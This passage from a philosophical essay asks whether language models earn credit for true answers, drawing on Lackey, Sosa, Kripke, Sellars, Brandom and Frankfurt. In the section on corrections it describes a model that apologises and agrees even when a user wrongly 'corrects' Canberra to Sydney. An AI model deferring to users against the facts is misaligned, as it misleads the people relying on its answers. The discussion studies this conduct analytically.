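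Lackey compares Morris with someone in Barney's position, who sees the only real barn among many façades. Credit theorists have usually said that such a person is right by luck and so earns no credit. Yet his eyesight does far more to explain his true belief than Morris's choice of passer-by does to explain Morris's. If credit theorists require a large contribution, they can deny credit to people who are right by luck, but they must also deny it to Morris, who knows. Accepting a small contribution would give credit to Morris, but also to people who are right by luck.

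Wayne Riggs, another credit theorist, replies that Morris doesn't know where the tower is, because believing a stranger picked at random is a terrible way to form beliefs. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, answers that Morris isn't that gullible. He wouldn't have believed someone who was obviously drunk or who said the tower was in France. He also knows something about how people usually give directions. She thinks these modest precautions are enough for knowledge, but they don't explain why he is right about the two blocks.

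Greco's first reply was that a good listener can tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones, and that Morris's success is due to this ability. But Morris could not have told an honest resident from a confused one, because they look much alike. If knowledge required this ability, we would know much less than we think. Lackey points out that if the woman beside you on a plane said her name was Amanda, or that she was a nurse, you couldn't tell whether she was lying. A pupil new to American history can't tell when the teacher has the dates of the wars slightly wrong.

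A language model has one advantage over Morris because it draws, in effect, on the answers of thousands of passers-by. Even the copier, which only counts answers, is protected against one confused resident, though it is less protected if most of the people it counts took their answer from the same faulty guidebook.

### Can credit be shared?

Sosa replies to Lackey that Morris deserves partial credit. In American football, a quarterback who throws a touchdown pass deserves some credit for the touchdown, although it also depends on the rest of the team. Sosa thinks that someone who learns from another person similarly exercises a small competence of his own within the larger competence of a social group.

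Lackey doubts that Morris has done even as much as the quarterback. She compares him to a quarterback who knows not to throw the ball to the other team or the crowd, but has no idea that the player who catches it is well placed. She also doubts that the group deserves the rest of the credit. Morris got the right directions because the woman he asked knew Chicago. If he had asked someone who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building, he would have got the wrong directions, even though he would have belonged to the same society with the same general competence.

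Lackey's main objection is that if knowledge requires only partial credit, some beliefs that are true by luck will count as knowledge. Sosa had tried to prevent this by distinguishing why someone has a belief from why it is correct. In the usual Gettier cases, he said, the person's competence explains only why she has the belief. Lackey responds with the case of Isabella, a student who spends three days on a long mathematical proof. On the first night her roommate secretly removes a negation sign from one step, and on the second night the roommate adds one to another. The two changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Her careful work is part of why the conclusion is correct, so she deserves partial credit for it, but she was too lucky to know that it is true.

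This seems to show that partial credit is not enough for knowledge, but it doesn't show that the idea is useless. We can credit Isabella with the many steps she got right while denying that she knows the result, and we can do the same for a language model.

Greco later changed his account. In the preface to his 2020 book *The Transmission of Knowledge*, he traces his interest in testimony, or learning from what others tell us, to an objection to virtue epistemology, and he names Lackey. In the chapter *Joint Agency and the Role of Trust in Testimonial Knowledge*, he proposes that a speaker and a hearer act together when they pass on knowledge. This is like giving a gift or passing a ball, and Greco thinks it can't happen where people are suspicious of each other or competing. The success is joint, and each person shares in it by doing their part competently, so Morris doesn't need to be the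 main reason he is right.

It is hard to see how a model could share credit with the writers of its training text in this way. Someone who compiled a gazetteer in 1998 was cooperating with readers, not with a machine that did not yet exist. But people also learn from speakers who aren't cooperating with them. A woman on a train might learn that a bridge is closed by overhearing two engineers say so, even though the engineers didn't want to be heard. Greco could say that she worked this out from evidence, namely what the engineers said when they thought they were alone. If a model's training is more like eavesdropping than catching a pass, its credit depends on how well it uses the text, and the tracker uses it better than the copier does.

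### Does it matter how one came by an ability?

Morris got an answer from someone else, which is different from getting an ability from someone else. Suppose a teacher shows a pupil how to add large numbers, and the next day the pupil works out that 3,417 + 2,685 = 6,102. Nobody told her this answer. She is right because she added the numbers herself, using the ability she learned from her teacher. If she deserved no credit because someone had taught her, then a doctor would deserve none for a diagnosis and a historian none for reading a manuscript correctly.

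We can't give credit only for abilities that people acquired by themselves, because learning anything requires some ability to learn. Suppose babies are born expecting a toy to still exist after someone covers it with a cloth. A baby did nothing to earn this expectation, but it is still hers, and it explains why she finds the toy when she reaches under the cloth. Everyone relies at some point on abilities they did not earn, so copying or inheriting an ability can't by itself cancel credit.

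The same defence doesn't work as well for copied answers. If copying an answer cancelled credit, most of what people know would stop being knowledge only if knowledge required credit, which Lackey denies. She can say that Morris knows where the tower is and deserves little or no credit for it. We can therefore deny credit to a system that merely repeats "Canberra" without concluding that Australians don't know their own capital.

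Capacity luck might still matter by giving people a reason to doubt themselves. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) imagines a scholar who tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford. He goes to Oxford and comes to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of their meaning and statements that depend on how the world is. He then learns that at Harvard he would have seen the same evidence and rejected the distinction. This may be a reason for him to be less confident in it.

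Elga says this depends on how Oxford influenced him. If it made him fall short of his own standards, for example by accepting weak arguments because local experts endorsed them, he should be less confident. He is like a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that she is flying so high that lack of oxygen could impair her judgement. She should doubt her calculation, even if she made no mistake. But if Oxford taught him different standards, and he has applied them properly, Elga thinks the coin toss gives him no special reason for doubt, and he can reasonably think he was lucky to go to the right university.

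In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Schechter disagrees about this second case. He argues that being reliable about a subject is striking, and that we should be uneasy about any view that makes it an accident. A man who believes God gave him his standards of reasoning because they were correct has some explanation of why he reasons well. If he believes instead that God picked them by tossing coins, he has no explanation and should usually be less confident that he is reliable.

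Schechter seems right that the two cases differ, and a language model can be in either position. We can explain why a model would be good at naming capitals, because most people who write about a capital have lived there, looked it up or learned about it from someone who had. It is harder to explain why a model would be good at dating anonymous letters if few of the people it learned from could do it.

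The two philosophers disagree about how confident the scholar should be, and neither says that he loses credit for reasoning well. With a chatbot, the question of how confident to be is mostly one for its users. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model on careful reference works or on a collection full of errors, and doesn't tell anyone the result. Users should not simply assume that they were lucky. Elga says much the same about someone who learns that a coin toss decided whether her experiences would be real or simulated, because we can ask whether to trust how things appear to us. Users can ask the same about a chatbot's answers. Their doubts would be reasonable even if the developer had used the careful reference works and the model was very competent.

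### If the capital had been Melbourne

Melbourne was the seat of Australia's parliament until 1927, and it could have stayed the capital. People would then have written that Melbourne was the capital, and a model trained on their text would have answered "Melbourne". This suggests that the model's answer depends on the facts, by way of the people who wrote about them. Let M stand for "Melbourne is the capital", W for "most writers say that it is" and A for "the model answers 'Melbourne'". With □→ as in the safety and sensitivity conditions, the argument is:

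1. M □→ W
2. W □→ A
3. Therefore, M □→ A

As it stands, this argument is invalid, because conditionals of this kind can't always be chained. The tracker shows why this matters. Suppose most writers would most easily have said "Melbourne" if a popular quiz show had spread the mistake while official records still listed "Canberra". The tracker would then have answered "Canberra", so the second premise is false of it. The conclusion is still true of it, because if Melbourne had been the capital, the records would have listed "Melbourne".

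We can make the argument valid by changing the second premise to (M ∧ W) □→ A, where ∧ means "and". On this version, the model would have answered "Melbourne" if Melbourne had been the capital and most writers had said so. But the premises are now true of both the copier and the tracker, so we can't use the argument to work out which of them a real model resembles. That depends on whether the original second premise is true of the model.

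The argument also assumes that the model preserves the truth of what it learns, not just its style. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, propose a rough test of whether a feature of the training text carries over into a model's output: the output would reliably have the feature if the text had it, and reliably lack it if the text did not. They think language models pass this test when the feature is making sense, since a model trained on gibberish would surely produce gibberish.

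A model can pass the test for sense and fail it for truth. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which makes sense but is false. A model that handled countries and cities this way would write fluently about capitals but usually name the wrong ones. To answer "Canberra" reliably, a model has to match each country with the right city, and the writers can't do that for it.

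Suppose most writers give the right answer to 95 of 100 questions about capitals, and a model gives the majority answer 98 per cent of the time. It will get about 93 questions right, since 95 × 0.98 = 93.1. Roughly five of its mistakes come from the writers, and two are its own. A second model gives the majority answer only 80 per cent of the time, so it gets 76 right. Both models learned from the same text, so the difference of 17 answers arises because the first model is better at retaining and retrieving what people wrote.

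Even the copier can therefore earn some credit for copying well, but the writers are the ones who found out where parliament sits.

### A teacher who doesn't believe what she teaches

A source can give people knowledge that it doesn't have. In another of Lackey's examples, Stella, a schoolteacher, is a creationist for religious reasons. She recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks a teacher should teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from an earlier species, *Homo erectus*. They believe her, and Lackey holds that they come to know it. Stella doesn't know it, because she doesn't believe it.

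Some philosophers object that the knowledge still comes from people who have it. Biologists know about evolution, and Stella merely passes on what they found. This is a fair account of where the knowledge began, and it also fits a language model. But it also means that knowledge can reach the pupils through someone who doesn't have it. If so, lacking beliefs would not by itself prevent a model from giving its users knowledge.

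Stella has judged where the evidence points, and if it had pointed the other way, she would have taught something else. A substitute teacher might read the same lesson aloud from the textbook with no idea whether it is any good. If someone had swapped the book for a bad one, he would have read that out instead. His pupils may still gain as much knowledge as Stella's, provided that the school chooses its textbooks carefully and the pupils have no reason to distrust him. But only Stella earns credit for choosing what to teach.

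Someone can also earn credit for a correct answer without passing on knowledge. A careful chemist might work out that her town's water is unsafe, but if she is known for practical jokes, her neighbours can't reasonably take her word for it and so don't learn it from her. She has still earned credit for her answer. We therefore can't measure a model's credit by how much its users learn from it.

There is also some doubt about whether models give testimony at all. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate, and he presumes that present AI systems have no intentions. He proposes reasoning about them as if they were human speakers where the likeness is close enough. The thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* concludes that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances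 but not a credible testifier of the standard kind. Both positions allow people to rely on a model's answer for good reasons, which is all the comparison with the substitute teacher requires.

### Libraries and librarians

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe language models as cultural technologies rather than intelligent agents. Like writing and printing, the models help people pass on what they already know. The researchers contrast imitation with the way children find things out by looking, experimenting and working out what causes what. They were writing about the models of 2023, and they say in their subtitle that models can't "(yet)" do what children can.

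Their contrast is useful, but transmission and concern for the truth can go together. An encyclopedia editor may never discover anything, but she compares sources, rejects bad ones and corrects misprints, so what she transmits depends on the evidence. Calling a model a cultural technology therefore doesn't settle whether it works more like the editor or the printing press.

Lederman and Mahowald call the view that models are only cultural technologies "bibliotechnism", and at first they defend it. To the objection that models, unlike photocopiers, can write new sentences, they reply that new sentences can still get their meaning from old ones. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to the poet, because of its causal connection to what the page's author wrote. A model's words can get their meanings in the same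 way. Its new sentences can make sense as wholes because the model is sensitive to whether its training text makes sense.

They then raise a harder problem for bibliotechnism, which is that models seem able to invent names. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a new name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is apparently Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him by that name. If so, the name can't have got its reference from earlier uses.

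A defender of bibliotechnism could trace the name's meaning to the intentions of other people, such as the raters who helped train the model, its developers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each suggestion. For example, if a program that strings words together at random happened to produce the same request, they think the model's reply would still refer to Robespierre, though no user had intended anything. They consider the appeal to readers the most promising, but a reader could also find meaning in marks the wind made in sand, and those marks mean nothing.

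They suggest instead that the model may have intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind that some philosophers accept, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if assuming it does explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should count invented names as some evidence that models have such states, which would make them more like librarians than libraries.

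Even if they are right, the model may not deserve credit for its answers. A librarian who has beliefs and intentions can still repeat whatever the nearest book says. The Robespierre example is also weak evidence of competence, because a program could produce a similar reply by changing the name throughout a biography of him.

Lederman and Mahowald's other example is more relevant to credit. They propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe it using those names. They expected models to succeed but did not show that models do. Suppose a model draws a house, calls its chimney "Blip" and correctly says that Blip is to the left of the door. Because the picture is new, nobody has supplied the answer. People supplied English and many examples of how to describe pictures, but the model itself would have had to match the description to the picture.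 The model would be like the pupil who learned to add from her teacher and then did a new sum.

### An encyclopedia, a pupil and a model

Suppose someone wants to know the capital of Australia, and then whether Canberra or Melbourne is further north. Canberra is further north, at about 35 degrees south compared with Melbourne's 38 or so. An encyclopedia, a pupil and a language model can all help with both questions, but each contributes something different.

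| Task | Encyclopedia | Pupil | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the capital | Stores the answer, which the reader looks up | Remembers what her teacher told her | Produces an answer from what it learned from many writers |
| Comparing the latitudes | Gives both figures, which the reader compares | Compares the figures herself | May compare the figures or repeat someone's comparison |
| Dealing with a misprint in one source | Keeps the misprint until an editor corrects it | May notice that it conflicts with her atlas | May repeat it or go by better sources |

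For the first question, the pupil deserves little more credit than the encyclopedia. Both got the answer from other people, and most of the credit for its being true belongs to those who found it out and checked it. The pupil does deserve some for understanding the question and remembering the answer. A model also has to work out what is being asked, often from wording that is new to it, whereas an encyclopedia's reader has to do this themselves.

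The second question requires more of the pupil. She got the two latitudes from an atlas, and a teacher taught her that a higher latitude in the southern hemisphere is further south, but she drew the conclusion herself. A model that reaches its answer by comparing latitudes deserves the same kind of credit, even though it learned both the figures and the method from people. If it only repeats a sentence from a travel blog, the credit for the comparison belongs to the blogger.

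## What separates following a standard from merely conforming to it?

Suppose two pupils correctly answer that Canberra is further north than Melbourne. One compared the cities' latitudes, while the other always picks the city whose name comes first in the alphabet. Both answers conform to the rule about latitudes, but only the first pupil is following it. Kant drew a similar contrast in morals with a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because it is good for business. Philosophers have found it hard to say what this difference consists in, even though it looks obvious in these cases.

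### Plus and quus

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When his teacher objects, he says he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he understood the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000, and so on". Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both that rule and the teacher's.

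Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke invents a function called "quus":

- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

All her past sums fit both functions. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she has always meant quus by "plus", so she should answer 5 if she wants to use the word as she did before. He is challenging her to find a fact about herself that shows she meant addition, not disputing that 68 and 57 add up to 125. Her past answers don't show it. If she says that she learned to add by counting two heaps of stones together, he replies that by "count" she may have meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps.

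She might answer that she was always disposed to say 125. Kripke has three objections to this. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and those mistakes aren't part of what she means by "plus". Finally, a rule determines what she ought to say, which can differ from what she is disposed to say. If the correct answer were whatever she was disposed to give, she could never be wrong.

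This also applies to a trained network. Suppose a developer trains a small network on sums in which every number is below 57. The network would score perfectly on these examples whether it had learned plus or quus. Suppose we then test it and it answers 125 to 68 + 57, but gets a third of its sums wrong when the numbers have 40 digits. We would naturally call these mistakes in addition, but they would be correct if the network were computing some strange function that matches addition only for shorter numbers. The weights determine what the network will output, but not which outputs are mistakes. Kripke similarly says that whether a calculating machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to do.

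The argument doesn't show that only people follow rules, because a complete record of the woman's brain would leave the sceptic with the same question. It also undermines ordinary tests of chatbots less than one might expect. Someone who types "68 + 57" is asking about addition, so 125 is the right answer, whatever the network means by the plus sign, if it means anything. The sceptic can deny that the person was asking about addition, but then nobody ever asks about it, and the correctness of human answers is as doubtful as that of the model's. If we set that doubt aside, we can still investigate whether the network's answers keep matching addition in new cases, and why.

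Paul Horwich defends dispositions by idealising them. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, explain that for Horwich a word gets its meaning from a law about which sentences containing it speakers regularly accept, and in which circumstances. Like the ideal gas laws, this law holds only when nothing interferes, so a slip doesn't count against it. The network's errors with 40-digit numbers might be such slips, for example if they disappeared when it had room to write out the carrying. But it is hard to say what counts as interference without assuming that the network is adding. A defender of quus could say that something interferes whenever the network answers 125. Ruth Millikan looks instead to what a disposition is for, which on her view depends on what past selection favoured.

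Kripke's own solution, which he finds in Wittgenstein, appeals to the woman's community. No fact about her alone makes it true that she means addition, but her community counts her as adding if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and corrects her when they don't. *Asymmetric Communication* relies on this solution when it says that a machine can produce arithmetical sequences without following the rule of addition, because nothing about an isolated system determines what counts as continuing correctly. But the same is true of an isolated person, and a chatbot is hardly isolated, since its developers score its sums and its users complain when they are wrong. Anyone who thinks that correction makes a child a rule-follower but leaves a network merely conforming needs a further reason.

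### Trainers and trainees

Wilfrid Sellars's work helps distinguish following a standard from merely conforming to it. He began with a puzzle about how people learn a language. If speaking a language meant obeying its rules, a learner would first have to understand those rules. For that she would need another language with its own rules, and so on without end.

Sellars escaped the regress by describing something between obeying a rule and conforming to it by accident, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. By his 1974 definition, which Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, such behaviour shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to behave that way and weakened the tendency to behave otherwise. Nobody has to intend the pattern while producing it. His example from nature is the dance a honeybee uses to direct other bees to food. The bee knows no rules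 of dancing, but its turns and wiggles don't form the dance by accident, because bees that danced badly would have brought less food to the hive.

Sellars also distinguished two kinds of rule. A rule of action tells someone what to do, as in "If it rains, close the windows", and she has to understand it to obey it. A rule of criticism says how something ought to be, and that thing needn't understand anything. For example, a clock ought to chime on the quarter hour. The clock can't obey this rule, but the rule implies that the clock's keeper ought to make sure it chimes on time.

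Children start out like the clock, and their parents like the keeper. The parents understand that it ought to be the case that children say "red" of red things in daylight, so they praise a child who says "red" of a tomato and correct her when she says it of a lemon. She comes to conform to the rule without having heard of it. Janović and Babič reverse the labels and assign rules of action to the learners, but on Sellars's account the trainers are the ones who act on rules. The child's correct answer is no accident, because people who understood what makes it correct trained her to give it.

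Sellars's account fits the pretraining of language models badly. The people who wrote the text often grasped the relevant standard, but they weren't training anybody, and the algorithm reinforces whichever word came next, including the errors. Reinforcement learning from human ratings is much closer to what Sellars had in mind. A rater prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" because she knows that Canberra is Australia's capital. When a program checks the answers, the programmer who decided what it should accept is in the position of the parents in Sellars's account.

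Human trainees eventually become trainers. Children learn to use words such as "correct" and "ought", start to criticise other people's mistakes and their own, and later bring up children themselves. Models already do some of a trainer's work, since developers use them to grade other models' answers. A grading model got its habits from reinforcement, as every human teacher did, so that alone doesn't set it apart. A better objection would be that the model is still a trainee, marking answers right only because they resemble answers that people have marked right before.

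We could investigate this by giving the model an unfamiliar mark scheme and asking it to mark other models' answers and then its own. The scheme might, for example, give no marks for correctly naming a capital unless the answer also names a source. If the model's marks followed the scheme even where it went against ordinary practice, we would have good reason to think the model was not only repeating old verdicts. It would have shown some grasp of the scheme, though not necessarily of truth. Sellars's account does not imply that a model must always remain a trainee.

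### The parrot that says "red"

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but iron also responds reliably to damp by rusting, and nobody thinks that it classifies its surroundings as damp. According to Brandom, the parrot has no idea how "That's red" relates to other claims. It doesn't take the remark to imply that the thing has a colour, to rule out its being green, or to follow from its being scarlet.

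In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad describes the view that grasping a claim means knowing what follows from it, what would be evidence for it and what it rules out. All of this depends on what else one accepts. For example, "It's red" suggests that a berry is ripe if it is a raspberry, but unripe if it is a blackberry.

A text-only model is almost the reverse of this parrot. It can explain at length what follows from a berry's being red, but it has never responded to a red berry. Sellars's account of language also includes such responses. A speaker moves from the world into language when she says "cable car" on seeing one, and out again when she steps off the tracks on hearing "Beware, cable car!" Models that accept photographs or operate other programs can do something like both. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from Emily Bender and her colleagues,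 can't mean parrots like Brandom's, because his parrot can't draw inferences at all and drawing inferences is what models do best.

Brandom adds a social requirement, which he calls keeping score. Someone who asserts a claim takes on a commitment. Other people may hold her to whatever follows from the claim, even if she hadn't thought of it, and may ask what entitles her to make it. If the claim conflicts with something else she accepts, she has to give one of them up or lose her entitlement to both.

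In November 2025, Muhammad kept score of a short conversation in which he asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban and favoured regulation, partly because AI companions can provide "genuine comfort". When he asked it to reconsider in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting", it made a stronger case for regulation but still opposed a ban. Finally, he stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claim and said that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a rational person would revise her view but did not revise its own, because it never said that its claim about comfort had been false.

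This seems harsh, since nobody had shown the model any such studies, and a careful person might also have answered, "If that's right, I'd have to reconsider." A change of vocabulary isn't new evidence either, so the model may have been right to keep its position. Muhammad admits that his test is narrow. A better test would be to give the model a real report that refutes one of its claims and check whether it also withdraws the conclusions it drew from that claim.

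### Corrections that don't last

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton holds that language models have norm-sensitivity but lack norm-responsibility. He defines norm-sensitivity as the capacity to track norms and adjust to them through learned patterns of behaviour. Norm-responsibility is the capacity to recognise oneself as bound by norms, own one's commitments and answer for violations. He regards the two as different in kind, so no amount of norm-sensitivity adds up to norm-responsibility.

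His evidence for norm-sensitivity is how models respond to correction. If a user says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the model apologises and agrees. This shows that it is sensitive to something, but perhaps only to a norm of deferring to users. The user could test whether it is sensitive to truth by also "correcting" Canberra to Sydney. A model that apologises both times is responding to the user and not to the facts. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models (2026)* lists resistance to revision among the things model outputs lack, and a system that tracks the truth needs some of it.

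Leighton names four capacities that norm-responsibility requires and that he thinks models entirely lack.

| Capacity | What it involves | Why he thinks models lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Recognising a statement as one's own commitment | They produce likely words without understanding that this creates obligations |
| Reflexive acknowledgement | Seeing that what one said conflicts with the evidence | Their apologies are learned responses |
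| Justification | Giving reasons and understanding what the reasons are for | They give contradictory reasons in different contexts and sense no tension |
| Accountability | Bearing the consequences, including blame and loss of trust | Developers, deployers and users bear them instead |

Leighton supports this by pointing out that corrections don't last. If the user asks the same question in a new conversation, the model might again answer "Sydney". He takes this to show that no genuine revision occurred.

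But some chatbots now have memory. The software can save a note such as "I told this user that Sydney is the capital of Australia; it is Canberra" and add it to the prompt of a later conversation, so the correction lasts, at least for that user. Developers can also train later versions on conversations in which users corrected a mistake, which may change the answer that everyone gets. Leighton anticipates the point about memory and replies that retrieving a note is not the same as owning a commitment, which would require the system to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says next, and take responsibility for reconciling any conflict.

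Human amnesia suggests that forgetting a correction isn't good evidence that someone failed to acknowledge the mistake. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events. If he had said that Sydney was the capital of Australia and you had corrected him, he would soon have forgotten the exchange, but you wouldn't conclude that he hadn't acknowledged his mistake at the time. If he had written the correction in a notebook and looked it up the next day, you wouldn't object that the notebook was only an auxiliary store.

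It would matter more how someone who relies on a notebook responds when it contradicts what he is about to say. We can test a model in the same way. Suppose a user asks for help planning a move, and the model's memory contains two incompatible notes about when the lease ends. The model might pick one date and carry on, or it might point out the conflict, ask to see the lease and correct the wrong note. Leighton says that present systems treat their earlier reasoning as optional and calls this a familiar phenomenon, but he reports no experiment. A model that regularly pointed out and corrected such conflicts would meet his three requirements, as far as behaviour could show it. He could still insist that the model had no "I" to do the owning, but his argument would no longer depend on corrections that vanish.

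He also seems undecided about whether the gap is permanent. He writes that it isn't an engineering deficiency that better training will overcome, but a page later he says he is making no claim about what artificial systems could never achieve. These statements are consistent only if a future system could acquire responsibility by some route other than better training, such as a different architecture.

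### Can a model assert anything?

Several philosophers have approached the same distinction by asking whether models can make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They add the second requirement because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms. In their view, a base model fails the first requirement, and a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but still fails the second.

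A user can click thumbs-down on an answer, which may change a later version of the model. Whether this counts as a sanction depends on whether a sanction requires a target with something to lose. A person known for false statements loses other people's trust, which she usually cares about. As far as anyone knows, the model loses nothing that matters to it. But that has little to do with whether its answers are sensitive to truth. A historian could be scrupulous even if she were so rich and solitary that nobody could make her suffer for her errors.

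If the model can't assert anything, someone else may be asserting something through it. Butlin and Viebahn discuss proxy assertions, which AI systems generate on behalf of people, as when a company's chatbot tells customers about refunds. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* doubts that this settles the question, because the commitments and entitlements that come with speech hold between the parties to a conversation, and the chatbot's owner isn't one of them. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, prefer to place chatbots in a middle category, "proto-assertors".

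Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that people pass on knowledge by assertion when they cooperate in Paul Grice's sense, which means giving what the conversation needs. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take her partner's conversational goal properly into account and act accordingly, usually by saying something relevant, informative and true. If she does this for you and you don't do it for her, you are taking unfair advantage of her. Discursive respect in a joint conversation therefore creates an obligation to return it.

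Almotahari uses this to test for respect indirectly. If you walk away from a friend mid-sentence, you owe her an explanation or an apology, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is mid-sentence. You would owe it something if it had discursive respect for you, so it has none. Some people do feel that they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to video game players who dislike hurting a virtual dog, although they know it isn't real.

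Even if Almotahari is right about the browser tab, his conclusion is open to doubt. He himself suggests that we owe models nothing because they can't suffer the kind of harm that disrespect causes. In that case, a system might be thoroughly disposed to work out what you want to know and get it right, and you would still owe it nothing. The browser tab also doesn't distinguish the copier from the tracker, since nobody owes either of them an apology. Almotahari's conclusion is compatible with considerable sensitivity to truth. He allows that models may have knowledge of the world and that people may gain knowledge from them, though more as we gain it from a reliable clock or an animal's alarm call than from someone who gives us her word.

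*Asymmetric Communication* goes further than any of these. It gives three conditions that set models apart from their users: only the human recipient enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable, and an output has no practical standing until a human takes it up. These conditions hold however capable the model becomes, because having a normative status means having a place in a practice where participants assess one another, and no behaviour can show that a system has such a place. The paper leaves open whether future institutions might give machines one.

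This may well be right about standing, but an answer can be correct without having standing. Suppose a model writes a valid proof and the file is deleted before anyone opens it. The proof was valid even though it never had standing in any human practice. People established what counts as a proof, but they don't have to read each one to make it valid.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit, which is speech without concern for the truth, from lying, in which the speaker has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that ChatGPT bullshits in this sense, because it can't be concerned with truth and its makers designed it to produce text that merely looks like statements that could be true or false. They think "bullshit" describes its errors better than "hallucination" does.

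Landes (2025) says in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* that when a model names the capital of Canada, it doesn't care about telling you the right answer, whether or not its answer is correct, because there is "nothing there to do the caring". If so, the model deserves no more credit for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

Frankfurt's definition of bullshit is hard to apply to language models. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he says that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about what he is up to, and a system with no intentions can't try to deceive anyone. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish a weaker kind of bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from a stronger kind that also requires an intention to mislead. They are confident only that models produce the weaker kind. Almotahari thinks that even this may credit models with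 too much, because an ordinary bullshitter at least understands how truth ought to govern what people say, which is partly why we blame him.

A more serious difficulty is that not caring about the truth is different from not tracking it. Landes imagines a friend who has no idea how long he slept but says three hours because three sounds like a low number. You can't infer anything about his sleep from his answer. A clock doesn't care what time it is either, but you can infer the time from it because its maker arranged for the hands to keep pace with the hours. The friend's attitude explains why he answered as he did, but his answer is useless because he would have given it however long he had slept.

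A model might be like the friend on some questions and like the clock on others. Landes argues that it is like the friend because it only predicts likely words. This is the redescription fallacy again, since a system might predict well by tracking the facts. To find out whether models do this, we have to look at how their answers vary with the facts and the evidence, which no definition of bullshit can tell us.

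Landes is more hopeful about using models than his premise suggests. In an example, he is bored in front of Monet's haystack paintings and pretends to have noticed that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. His companion looks carefully and sees that it does. She has learned something from bullshit because she could check it herself. Landes recommends using models for things we can check in the same way, such as arguments and computer code. This is sensible advice whichever side is right, but it would also rule out asking a model for train times, which people do with some success.

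### Are people pattern completers too?

All of these accounts contrast the model with a person who grasps a rule. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, question this picture of people, proposing that they act by completing patterns, much as language models do. On their view, a person making a choice in effect asks herself how someone like her usually behaves in such circumstances, and completes the answer. They were arguing against theories on which people maximise some measure of reward, not against Sellars or Leighton, but if they are right, being a pattern completer doesn't rule out following norms.

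Their definitions are precise enough to test. Suppose someone's memory contains examples of people doing *a* in a certain situation, and we replace a fraction *f* of those examples with ones of people doing *b* instead. The person is sensitive to convention if replacing all of them (*f* = 1) makes her less likely to do *a* and more likely to do *b*. The version that takes account of context also requires *b* to become steadily more likely as *f* increases.

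A sanction is any social signal that makes the less likely of two actions the more likely one, such as a frown that makes someone lower her voice. Sanctions can also influence bystanders. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister won't hear you, but your friend learns what you expect of prime ministers. On this theory, behaviour is normative when a widespread convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative.

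Sellars's trainers then have no special position, because parents who correct a child are themselves completing a pattern of correction they learned from other people. If the parents can state the rule, Leibo and colleagues call it explicit and place it in memory. A rule they know only as a habit, like how close to stand to a stranger, is implicit and stored in the brain's connections. With enough practice, an explicit rule becomes implicit.

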